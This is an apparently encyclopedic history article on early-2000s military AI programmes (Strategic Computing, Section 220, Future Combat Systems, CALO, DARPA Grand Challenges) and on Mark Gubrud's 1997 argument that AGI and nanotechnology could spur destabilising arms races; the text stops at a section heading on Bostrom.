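# Military AI and the fear of an arms race in the early 2000s

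## AI, armed forces and arms races around the year 2000

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that aims to build machines with abilities people associate with intelligence, such as understanding language, learning and solving problems. Armed forces, above all those of the United States, have paid for a large share of AI research since the early 1960s. Between about 1997 and 2007, a small number of physicists, officers, computer scientists and philosophers warned that states might race each other to build AI for war, neglect safety in order to finish first, and end up with machines that the public had no say over. Several of these writers worried just as much about robotics or nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules), so warnings from those years about "new technologies" are not always about AI.

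Military AI means software or machines that perceive, plan or decide for armed forces. It includes both a program that schedules cargo flights and a missile that searches for its own target. Autonomous weapons are a narrower category. They select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, so a drone whose crew picks every target remotely does not count. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term the physicist Mark Gubrud was already using in 1997, means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and made the case that it would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

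Military AI and a few crude autonomous weapons existed in 2000, but AGI and superintelligence were still forecasts. An argument that holds for one of these technologies may not hold for another. For example, a ban on autonomous weapons would not stop a civilian laboratory from developing AGI.

### What AI could and could not do

AI in 2000 was good at narrow tasks. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same year, Dragon Systems began selling a program that took dictation at a natural speaking pace, with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's funder of high-risk research, had supplied devices for use in Bosnia that translated spoken English phrases into Serbo-Croatian or Russian. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support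 for computing, more than 12,000 "expert systems" were in use, mostly unnoticed. These programs apply the rules of human specialists to one kind of problem, and they tended to fail when the problem changed slightly. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, called them brittle. The council noted that none of the AI products of the 1990s had shown general human intelligence.

The field also had a reputation for promising more than it delivered. Janega (2000), reporting on a talk with the president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, wrote that researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had boasted that computers would carry on fluid conversations by 2000. The public lost interest when computers failed to do so.

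Driving is probably the best gauge of what armies could expect from AI, since they wanted vehicles that could move without crews. A lecture given at the National University of Singapore (2005) lists as an AI feat a car that drove itself 98 percent of the time from Pittsburgh to San Diego, though a person worked the accelerator and brake on that trip. *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), a report by a National Research Council committee, found that machines could track a highway lane at 65 miles an hour, by day, by night or in rain, but could barely cope in towns. A system that detected most pedestrians also raised a great many false alarms. The vehicles perceived almost nothing beyond 60 to 80 metres, though the Army wanted them to assess the ground up to a kilometre ahead. The committee doubted that any of them could consistently drive for six minutes in moderate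 to heavy traffic without help.

A machine that could not reliably recognize pedestrians could not be trusted to choose targets among them. Identifying targets was easier in emptier settings. Since about 1980, the US Navy had mounted guns on its ships that could detect and shoot at incoming missiles on their own once a sailor switched them to automatic. Very little over open sea moves like a missile, so missiles were easy to distinguish from other objects.

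### Why defence money mattered

From the 1960s through the 1990s, DARPA provided most of the American funding for AI research. Its money turned a handful of small projects into a discipline and allowed the laboratories at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford to grow. J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who set up DARPA's computing office in 1962, held that AI was central to the agency's mission because advanced command-and-control systems would depend on it. According to the National Research Council, the Defense Department supplied about 84 percent of federal funding for basic and applied AI research combined in both 1984 and 1988.

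For the first decade or so, the researchers were fairly free to choose their work. In 1969, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. From then on, DARPA's managers had to show how the work would benefit the armed forces, and funding shifted towards applications.

The military had been involved in AI almost from the start, so the people who later feared an AI arms race did not have to imagine its interest in the field. But by 2000 AI research was becoming less dependent on the military. DARPA's budget for basic research in the information sciences, which included AI, fell from $35 million to $22 million a year between 1991 and 1996. Companies became more active over roughly the same years. The United States issued about 100 AI-related patents in 1985 and more than 900 in 1996,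 and private firms held the vast majority.

### Strategic Computing, 1983–1993

The United States had already tried once to build intelligent machines for war, on a large scale and with a foreign rival in mind. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan for a programme of the same name, proposed a new generation of computers that would see, understand speech, plan and reason. Three military projects would drive the research: a self-driving land vehicle for the Army, a "pilot's associate" to help fly combat aircraft for the Air Force, and a battle-management system for the Navy's carrier groups. Each needed vision, speech or expert reasoning, which required faster computers built with better chips. The agency estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million.

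DARPA complained that existing military computers could not adapt. In one example from a recent war, enemy aircraft approached a radar in a tight group of four and then split in four directions. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it lost them all. The logical fix was simple, but nobody in the field could make it, and programmers at home took several days. DARPA wanted machines that could cope with such surprises unaided, including "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" for reconnaissance and attack missions. It expected that defence against nuclear missiles would have to rely almost entirely on automated systems. It also claimed that these technologies would make a major war less likely by giving the United States a way to hold off larger armies.

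*Strategic Computing*, the standard history by Roland and Shiman (2002), attributes Congress's funding to four things that came together: a belief among DARPA's researchers that the technology was ripe, President Reagan's military build-up, the partnership of two forceful officials, and Japan. The Japanese government had announced a "Fifth Generation" programme to take the lead in advanced computing, with AI as its target. Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* recounts that a 1983 book on the Japanese challenge, by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, became required reading on Capitol Hill. Roland and Shiman write that many in Congress found Japan more alarming than the Soviet Union. Computer scientists also felt threatened by Japan, and saw that they could use the threat to get money.

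Strategic Computing cost $1,000,417,775.68 and did not produce machine intelligence. DARPA cancelled the land vehicle and the pilot's associate, but the Navy got two expert systems that were useful for planning. Speech recognition met or beat its 1983 targets, while computer vision and general-purpose expert systems, which had looked the most promising, disappointed the most. The managers turned to raw computing speed instead. The programme ended on 30 June 1993, largely unnoticed.

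There was one striking success. A logistics program called DART helped to plan the movement of American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, and Roland and Shiman pass on the claim, without vouching for it, that this alone repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI during the programme. The most valuable military AI of the decade, in other words, may have been a scheduling tool. (DARPA commissioned their history and then withdrew its money before they had finished, which is some reassurance that this is not just the agency's version.)

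This history offers support to both sides of the later argument. The Japanese programme did not overtake the United States. The American lead in AI and software grew over the decade, and some supporters of Strategic Computing conceded that Japan had taken the wrong approach. A group called Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility had feared that Strategic Computing would produce autonomous weapons, but it proved unable to. A sceptic in 2000 could reasonably say that in such scares a rival's announcement leads to spending on machines that don't work. But fear of a competitor that turned out to be no great threat had helped to secure a billion dollars, and nothing guaranteed that the next machine would fail.

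### One superpower and a "revolution in military affairs"

By 2000 the Soviet Union was gone and the United States had no military equal. An arms race needs at least two competitors, so this weakened the case for predicting one. American officers were mostly planning for smaller enemies. Schneider and Grinter (1998), in *Battlefield of the Future*, a collection from the US Air War College, worried about states such as Iraq, Iran and North Korea armed with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Because a massed army would be a target for such an enemy, Schneider advised spreading the troops out and concentrating their fire instead. Armies had been spreading out for a long time, from about 4,790 soldiers per square kilometre of the battle zone in the Napoleonic Wars to 2.34 in the Gulf War of 1991. An army with fewer soldiers in the battle zone depends more on sensors and computers to find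 the enemy and direct its weapons.

Officers called the larger change a "revolution in military affairs", meaning a shift in how armies fight that results from new technology combined with new organisation and doctrine. In the 1990s the technology was digital. In *The Real Military Revolution*, published in the journal of the US Army War College, Adams (2000) described American plans to dominate the battlefield by linking sensors, weapons and automated information systems in one network. Even foot soldiers would be connected, each with a computer under the rucksack, a video camera on the rifle and a screen in front of one eye.

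Adams thought the planners had not foreseen the consequences of this. Once every squad has its own stream of data and its own small robots, and only seconds to respond, headquarters cannot collect all the information and send back orders in time. Centralised command becomes, in his words, "someplace between difficult and impossible", and decisions fall to those on the spot, who in this article are still people rather than machines.

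After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States went to war in Afghanistan that October and in Iraq in March 2003. In both countries it came to fight insurgents who hid among civilians and buried bombs beside roads. Aircraft that could watch a house all day and robots that could approach a bomb before soldiers did now had an obvious use. Military budgets, which had shrunk after the Cold War, rose steeply. The wars brought money and urgency to military AI, but they did not give the United States a rival in an AI arms race, because the insurgents were not building AI.

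### Arms races and the security dilemma

An arms race is a build-up in which each rival arms because the other does. Many arms races stem from the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. The usual example is Britain and Germany before the First World War. Germany could regard its new battleships as protection for its coast and trade. Britain, which imported much of its food by sea, feared that the German fleet might one day starve it, so it built more ships. That gave Germany a reason to keep building. Both countries spent enormous sums without becoming noticeably safer.

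A security dilemma does not always lead to an arms race, and much military spending involves neither. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, uses a 1979 definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, who reserved the term "arms race" for rivals of roughly comparable strength whose competition makes their military spending grow abnormally fast. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes as high as 20 or 25. At 4 percent a year, a budget doubles in about eighteen years; at 20 percent, it doubles in less than four. Replacing old equipment with new is ordinary modernisation, even when a state has a particular enemy in mind. Other scholars set different thresholds or none, but most look for growth well above normal.

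Commercial competition also differs from an arms race because companies that race to sell the best speech recogniser want customers, and the losers can buy the winner's product. Commercial and military competition are hard to separate in AI because it is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a tank, as Scharre puts it. In Strategic Computing, for example, a military agency spent defence money partly to answer economic competition from Japan, an American ally. Japan was not arming against the United States, so this was not an arms race, though the distinction may not have mattered to members of Congress who voted for the money in 1983.

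This definition is of limited help, however, because AI could take up a tiny part of a military budget and still make a rival nervous enough to rush an untested system into service. Most people who wrote about the subject around 2000 were at least as concerned about that kind of danger as about the size of budgets.

### Who was talking about it

The people who wrote about these questions fell into four groups. Physicists who worked on arms control, among them Gubrud in the United States and Jürgen Altmann in Germany, studied how new weapons would affect stability between states. Military writers such as Adams asked what would become of the commander. The best-known technologist in the debate was Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who asked whether people should pursue some kinds of research at all. The rest met on two internet mailing lists. The Extropian list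 was for people who hoped that technology would free humanity from ageing and other natural limits. The self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started the other, SL4, for discussion of superintelligence and its consequences.

The discussion of military AI and arms races around 2000 was small, and it produced some papers, a few widely read articles and a great many emails. Most AI researchers took no part in it, and no government was negotiating limits on military AI.

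## What the programmes were and why their sponsors wanted them

After 2000, American sponsors of military AI rarely used that term. They asked Congress to fund unmanned vehicles, battlefield networks and software assistants, and they talked far more about American casualties than about foreign laboratories.

### The case for the machines

The bluntest sponsor was John Warner, a Virginia Republican who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. In an interview in Government Executive's *Senate chairman pushes unmanned warfare* (2000), he listed the country's war dead: almost half a million in the Second World War, over 35,000 in Korea, more than 50,000 in Vietnam, and no combat deaths in the 1999 air war over Kosovo. He thought the public would never again accept losses on the scale of the earlier wars, so machines would have to do the most dangerous work if the United States still meant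 to fight.

The sponsors' main argument, that soldiers cannot be killed in a tank they are not in, is hard to object to. Removing the crew also changes what a machine can do. Paul Hoeper, who was in charge of buying the Army's weapons, pointed out that combat vehicles carry tons of armour to protect the people inside, and that without it the Army could reach a distant crisis much sooner. A pilotless aircraft can make turns that would knock a pilot unconscious, and if the enemy shoots it down, there is nobody to take prisoner.

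Kent Kresa, the chief executive of Northrop Grumman, added an argument about money, which Warner placed in the Congressional Record under the title *Unmanned Combat Vehicle Initiative* (2000). Kresa cited calculations that a reusable unmanned aircraft dropping cheaper guided bombs would become less expensive than single-use cruise missiles in fewer than ten missions. He also thought commanders were already comfortable attacking without pilots. Cruise missiles had made 72 percent of the strikes in the four-day campaign against Iraq in December 1998, compared with 6 percent in the first four days of the 1991 war, though he admitted that the two campaigns differed greatly in scale. Northrop Grumman made drones, so Kresa had a commercial interest in the argument.

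More sensors also meant more information to read. Adams described a vicious circle in which staffs demand more information, the Army creates new organisations to supply it, and those organisations demand more information themselves. Philip Condit, the head of Boeing, asked in 2000 how anyone would combine everything that manned and unmanned vehicles collected and get it to the right person. Software that sorts the reports and picks out the urgent ones is an obvious answer, and DARPA soon funded some.

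Sponsors also wanted to preserve the American lead. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2000) presented its unmanned vehicles as one way to "maintain our military superiority". Superiority is usually defended as a deterrent, on the grounds that a government that expects to lose will not start a war and one that is hopelessly behind may not bother to compete. If so, a big enough lead would prevent an arms race. But rivals who fall behind could just as well work harder, and the committee did not argue the point. *The Pentagon's Robots*, published later by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, promised "significant competitive advantages" from military robots but warned that they would not make war bloodless.

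The case for these programmes did not depend on a competitor. When Warner and Kresa argued for unmanned vehicles, they named no country that was building its own. The enemy in the examples was Iraq. Boeing, for instance, was developing an unmanned aircraft that could bomb anti-aircraft sites repeatedly, so that a country like Iraq could not repair them between raids. In 1983 DARPA's supporters could point to Japan as a competitor, but in 2000 there was no equivalent.

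### Kurzweil's intelligent weapons

The fullest argument from speed came from outside the government. *May the Smartest Machine Win*, an essay by the inventor Ray Kurzweil (1993), describes how wars might be fought several decades into the twenty-first century. It is mainly about missiles, robot planes and other flying weapons. Kurzweil wrote it for *Library Journal* and republished it on his website in August 2001.

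Kurzweil thought American computers had won the Gulf War of 1991. The general's famous flanking move hardly mattered, in his view, because the allied forces could have gone in any direction they pleased. In future wars, he expected intelligent weapons to fight each other, going through their whole range of attacks and defences within seconds or even milliseconds. No person could react that fast, so the side with the more capable and reliable software would win. Territory, numbers of soldiers and firepower would matter less, and engineers would matter more. Kurzweil, who was writing for a library magazine, added that librarians would also matter more because they kept the engineers informed.

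Kurzweil did not think the software would be easy to write. A computer can work through every possible game of noughts and crosses. It cannot do that for chess, but it can play as well as people by searching a great many moves very fast. He estimated in 1993 that only one or two dozen people could still beat the fastest machines, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov four years later. Kurzweil put battle in a third and harder class of problem, in which weapons would need to recognise patterns and devise their own tactics. By that classification, success at chess gave generals very little evidence that computers could handle battle.

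The essay ends fairly hopefully. It argues that accurate weapons kill fewer bystanders, and that two societies might one day let their machines fight somewhere remote, such as outer space. The loser, left without machine defenders, would have to submit. This is the weakest step in the argument. Kurzweil conceded that nothing guaranteed such restraint and that some strategists would keep holding civilian populations hostage. A country that loses its advanced weapons can also keep fighting with crude ones, as the United States discovered in Iraq after 2003.

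Kurzweil also expected each generation of weapons to exploit the weaknesses of the one before. He gave this as a reason to value engineering libraries, though the pattern could fairly be described as an endless arms race.

### Section 220

Warner started pushing for robot planes and tanks in January 2000. By May his committee was proposing to add $246.3 million for them. The House and Senate settled on $146.0 million, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Senate and House Complete Conference on National Defense Authorization Bill* (2000). The plan became Section 220 of *Public Law 106–398*, the defence authorization act for fiscal 2001. The section aimed for one-third of the "operational deep strike force aircraft fleet" to be unmanned by 2010, and one-third of the "operational ground combat vehicles" by 2015.

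Congress wanted robots to make up a third of two narrowly defined fleets, though people often quote these goals as if they covered all military aircraft and vehicles. The aircraft fleet consisted of two kinds of stealth plane, the F-117 and the B-2, plus at least 30 new unmanned aircraft. The Air Force had 21 B-2s and some 50 F-117s, so a third of the combined fleet came to about three dozen robot planes. The ground vehicles were only those the Army would acquire through its Future Combat System programme, which hardly existed yet.

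The goals did not require AI either. The act specified "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", and its definition covered autonomous, semi-autonomous and remotely controlled machines, provided that the armed forces could recover and reuse them. This would have included a tank that a soldier steered by radio but excluded a cruise missile, however advanced its guidance.

Warner conceded that the dates were "a challenge", and compared himself to a man who fires a shotgun into the sky to get attention. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, had told him that the Air Force resisted stealth aircraft in the 1970s simply because they were DARPA's idea. So Section 220 reserved $100 million for programmes that DARPA would run jointly with the Army, Navy and Air Force, and required the Secretary of Defense to report on their schedules and on costs through 2030. It set no penalty for missing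 the goals.

Six years later, the Senate committee was still pushing for unmanned systems. According to *senators love robots* (2006), the committee's version of the 2007 defence budget would have made the Pentagon certify, before starting any new crewed system, that an unmanned one could not do the job.

### Future Combat Systems

The ground goal depended on an Army programme that RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems program* (2012) describes as the largest and most ambitious acquisition the Army had ever planned. Development began in May 2003. *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes a $108 billion investment in 18 kinds of ground vehicle, aircraft, sensor and munition, some with crews and some without, all linked by one network.

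The Army planned to replace heavy armour with information. The new vehicles would be light enough to deploy quickly but less able to withstand a hit than a heavy tank. They would rely on drones, ground sensors and other vehicles to find the enemy first, and on a network to pass on the warning. The plan therefore depended on the software, because if the network failed, soldiers would have thinner armour without the warnings meant to compensate for it.

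By 2006, another of GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* reports put the estimated cost of the Future Combat System at $160.7 billion, 76 percent more than at the start, and at about $200 billion with the 52 other programmes that had to work alongside it. Route Fifty's *GAO expresses doubts about FCS path* (2007) reported that a separate team of Pentagon cost analysts estimated $203 billion to $234 billion, partly because it expected the software to take longer. The Army did not accept the higher estimate, but the software kept growing. Nextgov's *GAO: Software design could hinder Future Combat System* (2008) gives a total of 95.1 million lines of code, almost three times the 2003 estimate. In spring 2008, GAO judged that what the Army had demonstrated was "well short of a program halfway through both its development schedule and its budget", as quoted in Government Executive's *GAO: Military should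 consider breaking up FCS* (2008).

Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the new armoured vehicles in April 2009. He doubted that better information could make up for thinner armour, given what roadside bombs were doing in Iraq and Afghanistan. It was a good objection, because a network can warn a crew about an enemy its sensors have found but is not much use against a bomb nobody has noticed. The Army had by then spent nearly $20 billion. The Pentagon memorandum that formally ended the programme, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *US Army's Future Combat Systems Program Formally Terminated*, kept some of the unmanned vehicles, sensors and networks as separate, smaller projects.

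### DARPA's cognitive systems and CALO

Future Combat Systems needed software, but it was not AI research. The AI research was at DARPA's Information Processing Technology Office, where the AI researcher Ronald Brachman became director in 2002. Brachman wanted programs that could reason about their own situation, learn from experience and cope with surprises, which he called cognitive systems. This was close to what DARPA had asked for in 1983, but with more emphasis on learning and less on hand-written rules.

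In 2003 the office began a five-year programme called Personalized Assistant that Learns. Its largest project was CALO, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes. The name plays on the Latin word for a soldier's servant. SRI International, a research institute in California, led about 300 researchers from some two dozen universities and companies. DARPA's first award was $22 million, and the whole project is usually said to have cost about $150 million.

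CALO was an office assistant. It worked out from a user's e-mail, calendar and files who was working with whom on what, and used this to rank messages, arrange meetings and collect the papers for them. The user could correct it or show it how to do a task. DARPA tested whether the system did better with what it had learned from its users than without it, which is a sensible way to distinguish learning from good rules written in by programmers.

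The military reason for all this was data overload. If software could handle an officer's routine paperwork, a headquarters would need fewer people and its commander would have more time to think. One component did reach the Army, in a command program called Command Post of the Future, where it let soldiers demonstrate a routine task once and have the computer repeat it. CALO chose no targets and controlled no weapons. (Total Information Awareness, the plan to search personal records for signs of terrorism, came from a different DARPA office.)

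### The Grand Challenges

DARPA's best-known AI project of the decade was a pair of races. Congress had given the agency the power to award cash prizes, and DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) explains why the first prize was for driverless vehicles. Drones were making good progress, but ground vehicles were not, because they had to deal with rocks, ditches and fences. Only a few research groups worked on the problem, and their prototypes often moved very slowly. DARPA wanted vehicles that could travel a long distance at 15 to 20 miles an hour. With Section 220's deadline approaching, it thought a prize would be the quickest and cheapest way to get them.

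DARPA cited Section 220 but went well beyond it. Congress had asked for "remotely controlled" technology, while the race rules required vehicles to drive themselves the whole way. An army has practical reasons to prefer this, since a remote-controlled truck still needs a driver and fails if the radio link does. Still, within three years a law about keeping soldiers out of danger had become a reason to build machines that needed no operator.

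DARPA's first race, on 13 March 2004, offered $1 million to the fastest vehicle to cover 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. DARPA picked the Mojave because it resembled the places where American forces were fighting in the Middle East. Teams could not use federal money. Of 106 applicants, 15 qualified, but none got a tenth of the way and nobody won the prize. Carnegie Mellon's vehicle, Sandstorm, went furthest, covering 7.4 miles before it left the road on a mountain switchback and got stuck on an embankment. A rock the size of a football stopped another vehicle at mile six. One flipped over at its first sharp turn, one kept backing away from bushes, and the entry from a California high school hit a wall in the starting area.

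DARPA doubled the money and tried again on 8 October 2005. This time 195 teams applied and 23 started. The route ran for 132 miles over a dry lake bed, gravel roads and tunnels to a steep pass with a sheer drop on one side, and the teams learned it only two hours before the start. Five vehicles finished, as DARPA (2006) told Congress:

| Vehicle or team | Average speed | Within ten hours? |
|---|---|---|
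| Stanley (Stanford) | 19.1 mph | Yes, in 6 hours 53 minutes |
| Red Team (Pittsburgh) | 18.6 mph | Yes |
| Red Team Too (Pittsburgh) | 18.2 mph | Yes |
| Gray Team (Louisiana) | 17.5 mph | Yes |
| TerraMax (Wisconsin) | 10.2 mph | Finished the next day |

Stanford took the $2 million. All but one of the 23 starters beat the best distance of 2004.

Most of the changes in those 19 months were to software. Stanley was an ordinary Volkswagen with five laser range finders, a camera and radar on its roof and six computers in its boot. Its program combined the readings into a map of where it could safely drive, then chose a direction and a speed. DARPA credited the success to vehicles that learned, through repeated exposure, to distinguish passable from impassable ground in their sensor readings. TerraMax, a very large truck, stayed in the desert overnight with its engine and computers running,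 and became the first ground vehicle on record to operate autonomously for more than a day.

DARPA declared that the race had shown "conclusively" that autonomous vehicles could cross rugged terrain at useful speeds and distances. The claim seems fair for supply runs through empty desert. But DARPA had closed the area to the public, and a crew with a wireless stop switch followed each robot. The agency admitted that driving in towns and working close to soldiers on foot were still unsolved problems.

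DARPA required team leaders in the races to be American citizens, and the officials it consulted all considered a strong American robotics base strategically important. But it also accepted applications from teams with members in Canada, France and New Zealand, and it published the teams' technical papers for anyone to read, which suggests that it was not desperate to keep the technology from a rival.

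### What can be counted

No line in the defence budget was called "AI". Stanford's $2 million came from a DARPA account named Land Warfare Technology, which had also paid for vehicles with drivers. Anyone who wants a total for military AI has to decide how much of each such account to include, and the answer can come out at almost anything. The figures that do exist measure different things:

| Money | Type | Amount | What the figure measures |
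|---|---|---|---|
| All Pentagon research, development and testing | Research and development | $38.9 billion | Authorised for fiscal 2001 |
| Basic and applied research within that | Research | $4.56 billion | Authorised for fiscal 2001 |
| Unmanned combat vehicles | Robotics | $146 million | Added by Congress for fiscal 2001 |
| CALO | AI research | About $150 million | Whole project, 2003–2008 |
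| Grand Challenge 2005 | Robotics and AI research | $9.8 million | One event, with prize |
| Future Combat Systems | Mostly procurement | $160.7 billion | Forecast for the whole programme, made in 2006 |

The first two figures come from the *Floyd D. Spence National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2001*, the act that contains Section 220. Warner's extra money for robots was about 0.4 percent of that year's research and development total. The same Congress approved $4.05 billion for a single aircraft carrier, nearly 28 times the extra money for robots.

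Future Combat Systems is by far the largest entry in the table, but the $160.7 billion was a forecast, and the Army never spent most of it. Much of it would have bought armoured vehicles and radios, so quoting it as spending on AI would be badly misleading. Leaving it out, however, would hide the fact that the Army's largest modernisation plan depended on a great deal of automated software. The Grand Challenge figure is too low, because Volkswagen, Intel and other sponsors, along with more than 1,000 volunteers, provided much of the money and labour for the vehicles.

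The projects meant mainly to make machines more intelligent were cheap by military standards. The 2005 race is better remembered than Future Combat Systems, though its cost was about one sixteen-thousandth of the forecast for that programme.

### Who would pull the trigger

In 2000 the sponsors described machines that people would control. Les Brownlee, who ran the Senate committee's staff, assured Air Force leaders that nobody wanted to remove pilots from the cockpit. In one scheme, a second crew member in a fighter would see through the cameras of an unmanned plane flying alongside and fire its weapons. Kresa described slightly more autonomous aircraft that "fly themselves" under "mission managers", but he too listed command and control among the unresolved issues.

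Later statements were more open-ended. The U.S. Department of Defense's roadmap for unmanned systems from 2007 to 2032 begins with administrative goals, such as getting the services to cooperate and share equipment, and leaves the measures of progress to future editions. Dyke Weatherington, a Pentagon official, was franker about autonomy, telling Gilmore in *Report Reflects Future for Military's Unmanned Systems* that the roadmap projected "an increasing level of autonomy", which would make new missions possible. He mentioned the possibility of aircraft that would think for themselves while attacking enemy air defences.

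Section 220 contains no rule on whether a machine may fire without a person's approval, and its definition covers fully autonomous vehicles. Robots drove so poorly in 2000 that Congress may not have thought the question urgent.

### Missed goals and civilian cars

Neither of Warner's goals was met. In 2010 the deep-strike fleet still had no unmanned aircraft. The closest was the X-47B, a jet meant to operate from aircraft carriers. *UAVs (Follow Up)* (2007) described it soon after Northrop Grumman won the contract, and it first flew in 2011, as a demonstrator. According to *Thinking About the U.S. Military's Next Generation UAS Force* (2013), the Pentagon had concentrated on fairly affordable surveillance drones for fighting insurgents and terrorists, in skies where the drones met little opposition.

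The ground goal also went unmet. Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says* reported that Heidi Shyu, the Army's acquisition chief, said shortly before the deadline that the Army would fall well short because reaching one-third had proved too expensive and too difficult technically. Read literally, the goal had already lapsed, because it covered only vehicles from Future Combat Systems, and there were none. Hoeper had said in 2000 that developing unmanned ground vehicles by 2015 would not be a problem. Condit had thought that finding the money to mass-produce them would be the hard part. Hoeper, the buyer, and Condit, a likely seller, were both too optimistic about the technology.

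Robots saved soldiers, as Warner had hoped. This was the benefit that mattered most to the sponsors, and it needed hardly any AI. The Heritage Foundation counted thousands of robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, some costing only a few thousand dollars. People steered them by remote control towards roadside bombs.

The AI research had its largest effects outside the armed forces. SRI turned part of the work on CALO into a company called Siri in 2007, and Apple bought it in 2010 and put the assistant on the iPhone. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, later started Google's self-driving car project, now Waymo. By the tenth anniversary of the first race, DARPA (2014) listed the information technology and car industries ahead of the Defense Department among those advancing the technology. R&D World traces the self-driving cars now operating in cities from San Francisco to Shanghai back to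 Section 220. The military results were more modest and included a version of TerraMax for the Marines. About two decades after Warner's deadlines became law, the Army's chief of staff told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Army was still "aggressively pursuing" unmanned ground vehicles. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, cited this testimony alongside the earlier goal.

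## The view that rival programmes would make war more likely

In 2000, the American sponsors of military robots had no rival programme in mind. But in 1997 Mark Gubrud, a physicist at the University of Maryland, had argued that competitors would eventually appear, and that the most advanced military technology would then make war more likely. His paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, is mostly about nanotechnology but has one section on AI. He presented it as a poster at the Foresight Institute's fifth conference on molecular nanotechnology.

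### Gubrud's argument

The paper is about what would happen if someone built an assembler, a hypothetical machine that makes things molecule by molecule, including copies of itself. Gubrud thought that assemblers and AGI might both arrive within the first few decades of the twenty-first century. His argument has four steps:

1. The new technologies would weaken nuclear deterrence.
2. Several countries would get them at about the same time.
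3. Each could then multiply its forces so quickly that none could afford to wait.
4. Once the forces were large and close together, whoever struck first would have an advantage.

During the Cold War, neither superpower could expect to win a nuclear war, because no attack could destroy all of the other side's weapons. Gubrud thought assemblers could change this. They could dig deep shelters for an entire population, perhaps within days, and build almost any number of missile interceptors. Insect-sized devices could slip into another country and disable its warheads. A government with these capabilities might come to believe it could survive a war with a nuclear power.

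He expected the other side to respond. The world had made about 125,000 nuclear weapons since 1945, and he thought the United States could build hundreds of thousands more with ordinary technology if it felt threatened. He therefore expected nuclear weapons to "remain a powerful deterrent" until nanotechnology was very refined. Yet he concludes, without qualification, that "deterrence will become obsolete". The two statements are hard to reconcile, and his reasoning better supports the more cautious one.

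The second step was a complaint that Pentagon planners always imagined an enemy who could not match American technology. Gubrud said their model was Iraq in 1991, which was outnumbered, a generation behind and without allies. He thought the United States led by a few years at most in the industrial technology that armies depend on. Developing assemblers early would be extremely expensive, and countries that waited a little could develop them for much less. He expected the United States, Japan and Europe to lead, with Russia, China, India and Israel close enough to join in.

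The third step in Gubrud's argument is that even a short delay could be decisive. An advanced assembler might copy itself in as little as fifteen minutes, so a country that started fifteen minutes late would have roughly half its rival's forces. A delay of one hour would leave it outnumbered 16 to 1. Gubrud thought an advantage of only a few to one might guarantee a successful surprise attack, so neither side could risk waiting. The build-up would slow only when materials or energy ran short, possibly within hours. He admitted that early assemblers would be slower and need special facilities, but even a doubling time of a few days would give a government very little time to negotiate.

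This race could happen without anyone wanting a war, as long as each country feared that the other might get far enough ahead to disarm it. Gubrud considered that fear the best reason to expect a race, though he doubted that any country would get that far ahead.

The danger of war comes from where the weapons would be. In the Cold War, missile submarines could hide in the ocean, and both sides could be fairly sure that theirs would survive an attack. Huge numbers of tiny sensors would find them. Opposing machines would fill the same waters and orbits, close enough to destroy each other almost instantly. A side that attacked everywhere at the same time would gain an advantage, since no warning can travel faster than light. The more machines there were, the closer together they would be and the less time the victim would have to react. On land, a border would separate the forces, so the time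 to react would be very short but would not shrink towards zero.

Gubrud added that two rivals would never be exactly equal. A country that knew it was weaker might build up in secret to gain a temporary lead, then strike before losing it. A dominant power that saw a challenger growing fast might attack while it still could.

He also expected political relations to worsen. Countries with assemblers could make at home what they now import, so they would have less trade to lose in a war, and the seabed and outer space would become worth fighting over. This argument is the most speculative part of the paper. As evidence that a race can get out of control, he pointed to the thirteen years between the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1949 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which came close to nuclear war. But the superpowers avoided nuclear war and lived with their arsenals for decades afterwards.

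Gubrud's remedy was to act before any race began. States would let each other monitor their territory for signs of a build-up, ban weapons in orbit, complete nuclear disarmament and eventually create a single international security system. He recognised that controls are easiest to agree in peacetime, when hardly anyone demands them. Jürgen Altmann later worked on limits of this kind in much more detail.

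### Where AGI came in

Gubrud made one of the earliest known uses of the term "artificial general intelligence". He used it for systems that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could take over essentially any industrial or military job. They would not have to be conscious or work like a brain. His examples included running a mine, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence and planning a battle.

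These jobs mattered to him because people limit how fast a country can arm. Engineers get tired, make mistakes and go home in the evening, and soldiers sometimes resist being sent into senseless wars. If AGI replaced them all, a government could order the whole system into action "without delay or resistance".

Gubrud therefore thought that AI alone could lead to "essentially the same dilemmas", even if assemblers proved unworkable. A fully automated industry could build more of itself, although much more slowly than an assembler. In the worst case, the two technologies would arrive together, with AGI designing better assemblers and assemblers building better computers for AGI. If assemblers came well before AGI, the world might have more time to get used to them.

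### Bostrom's version

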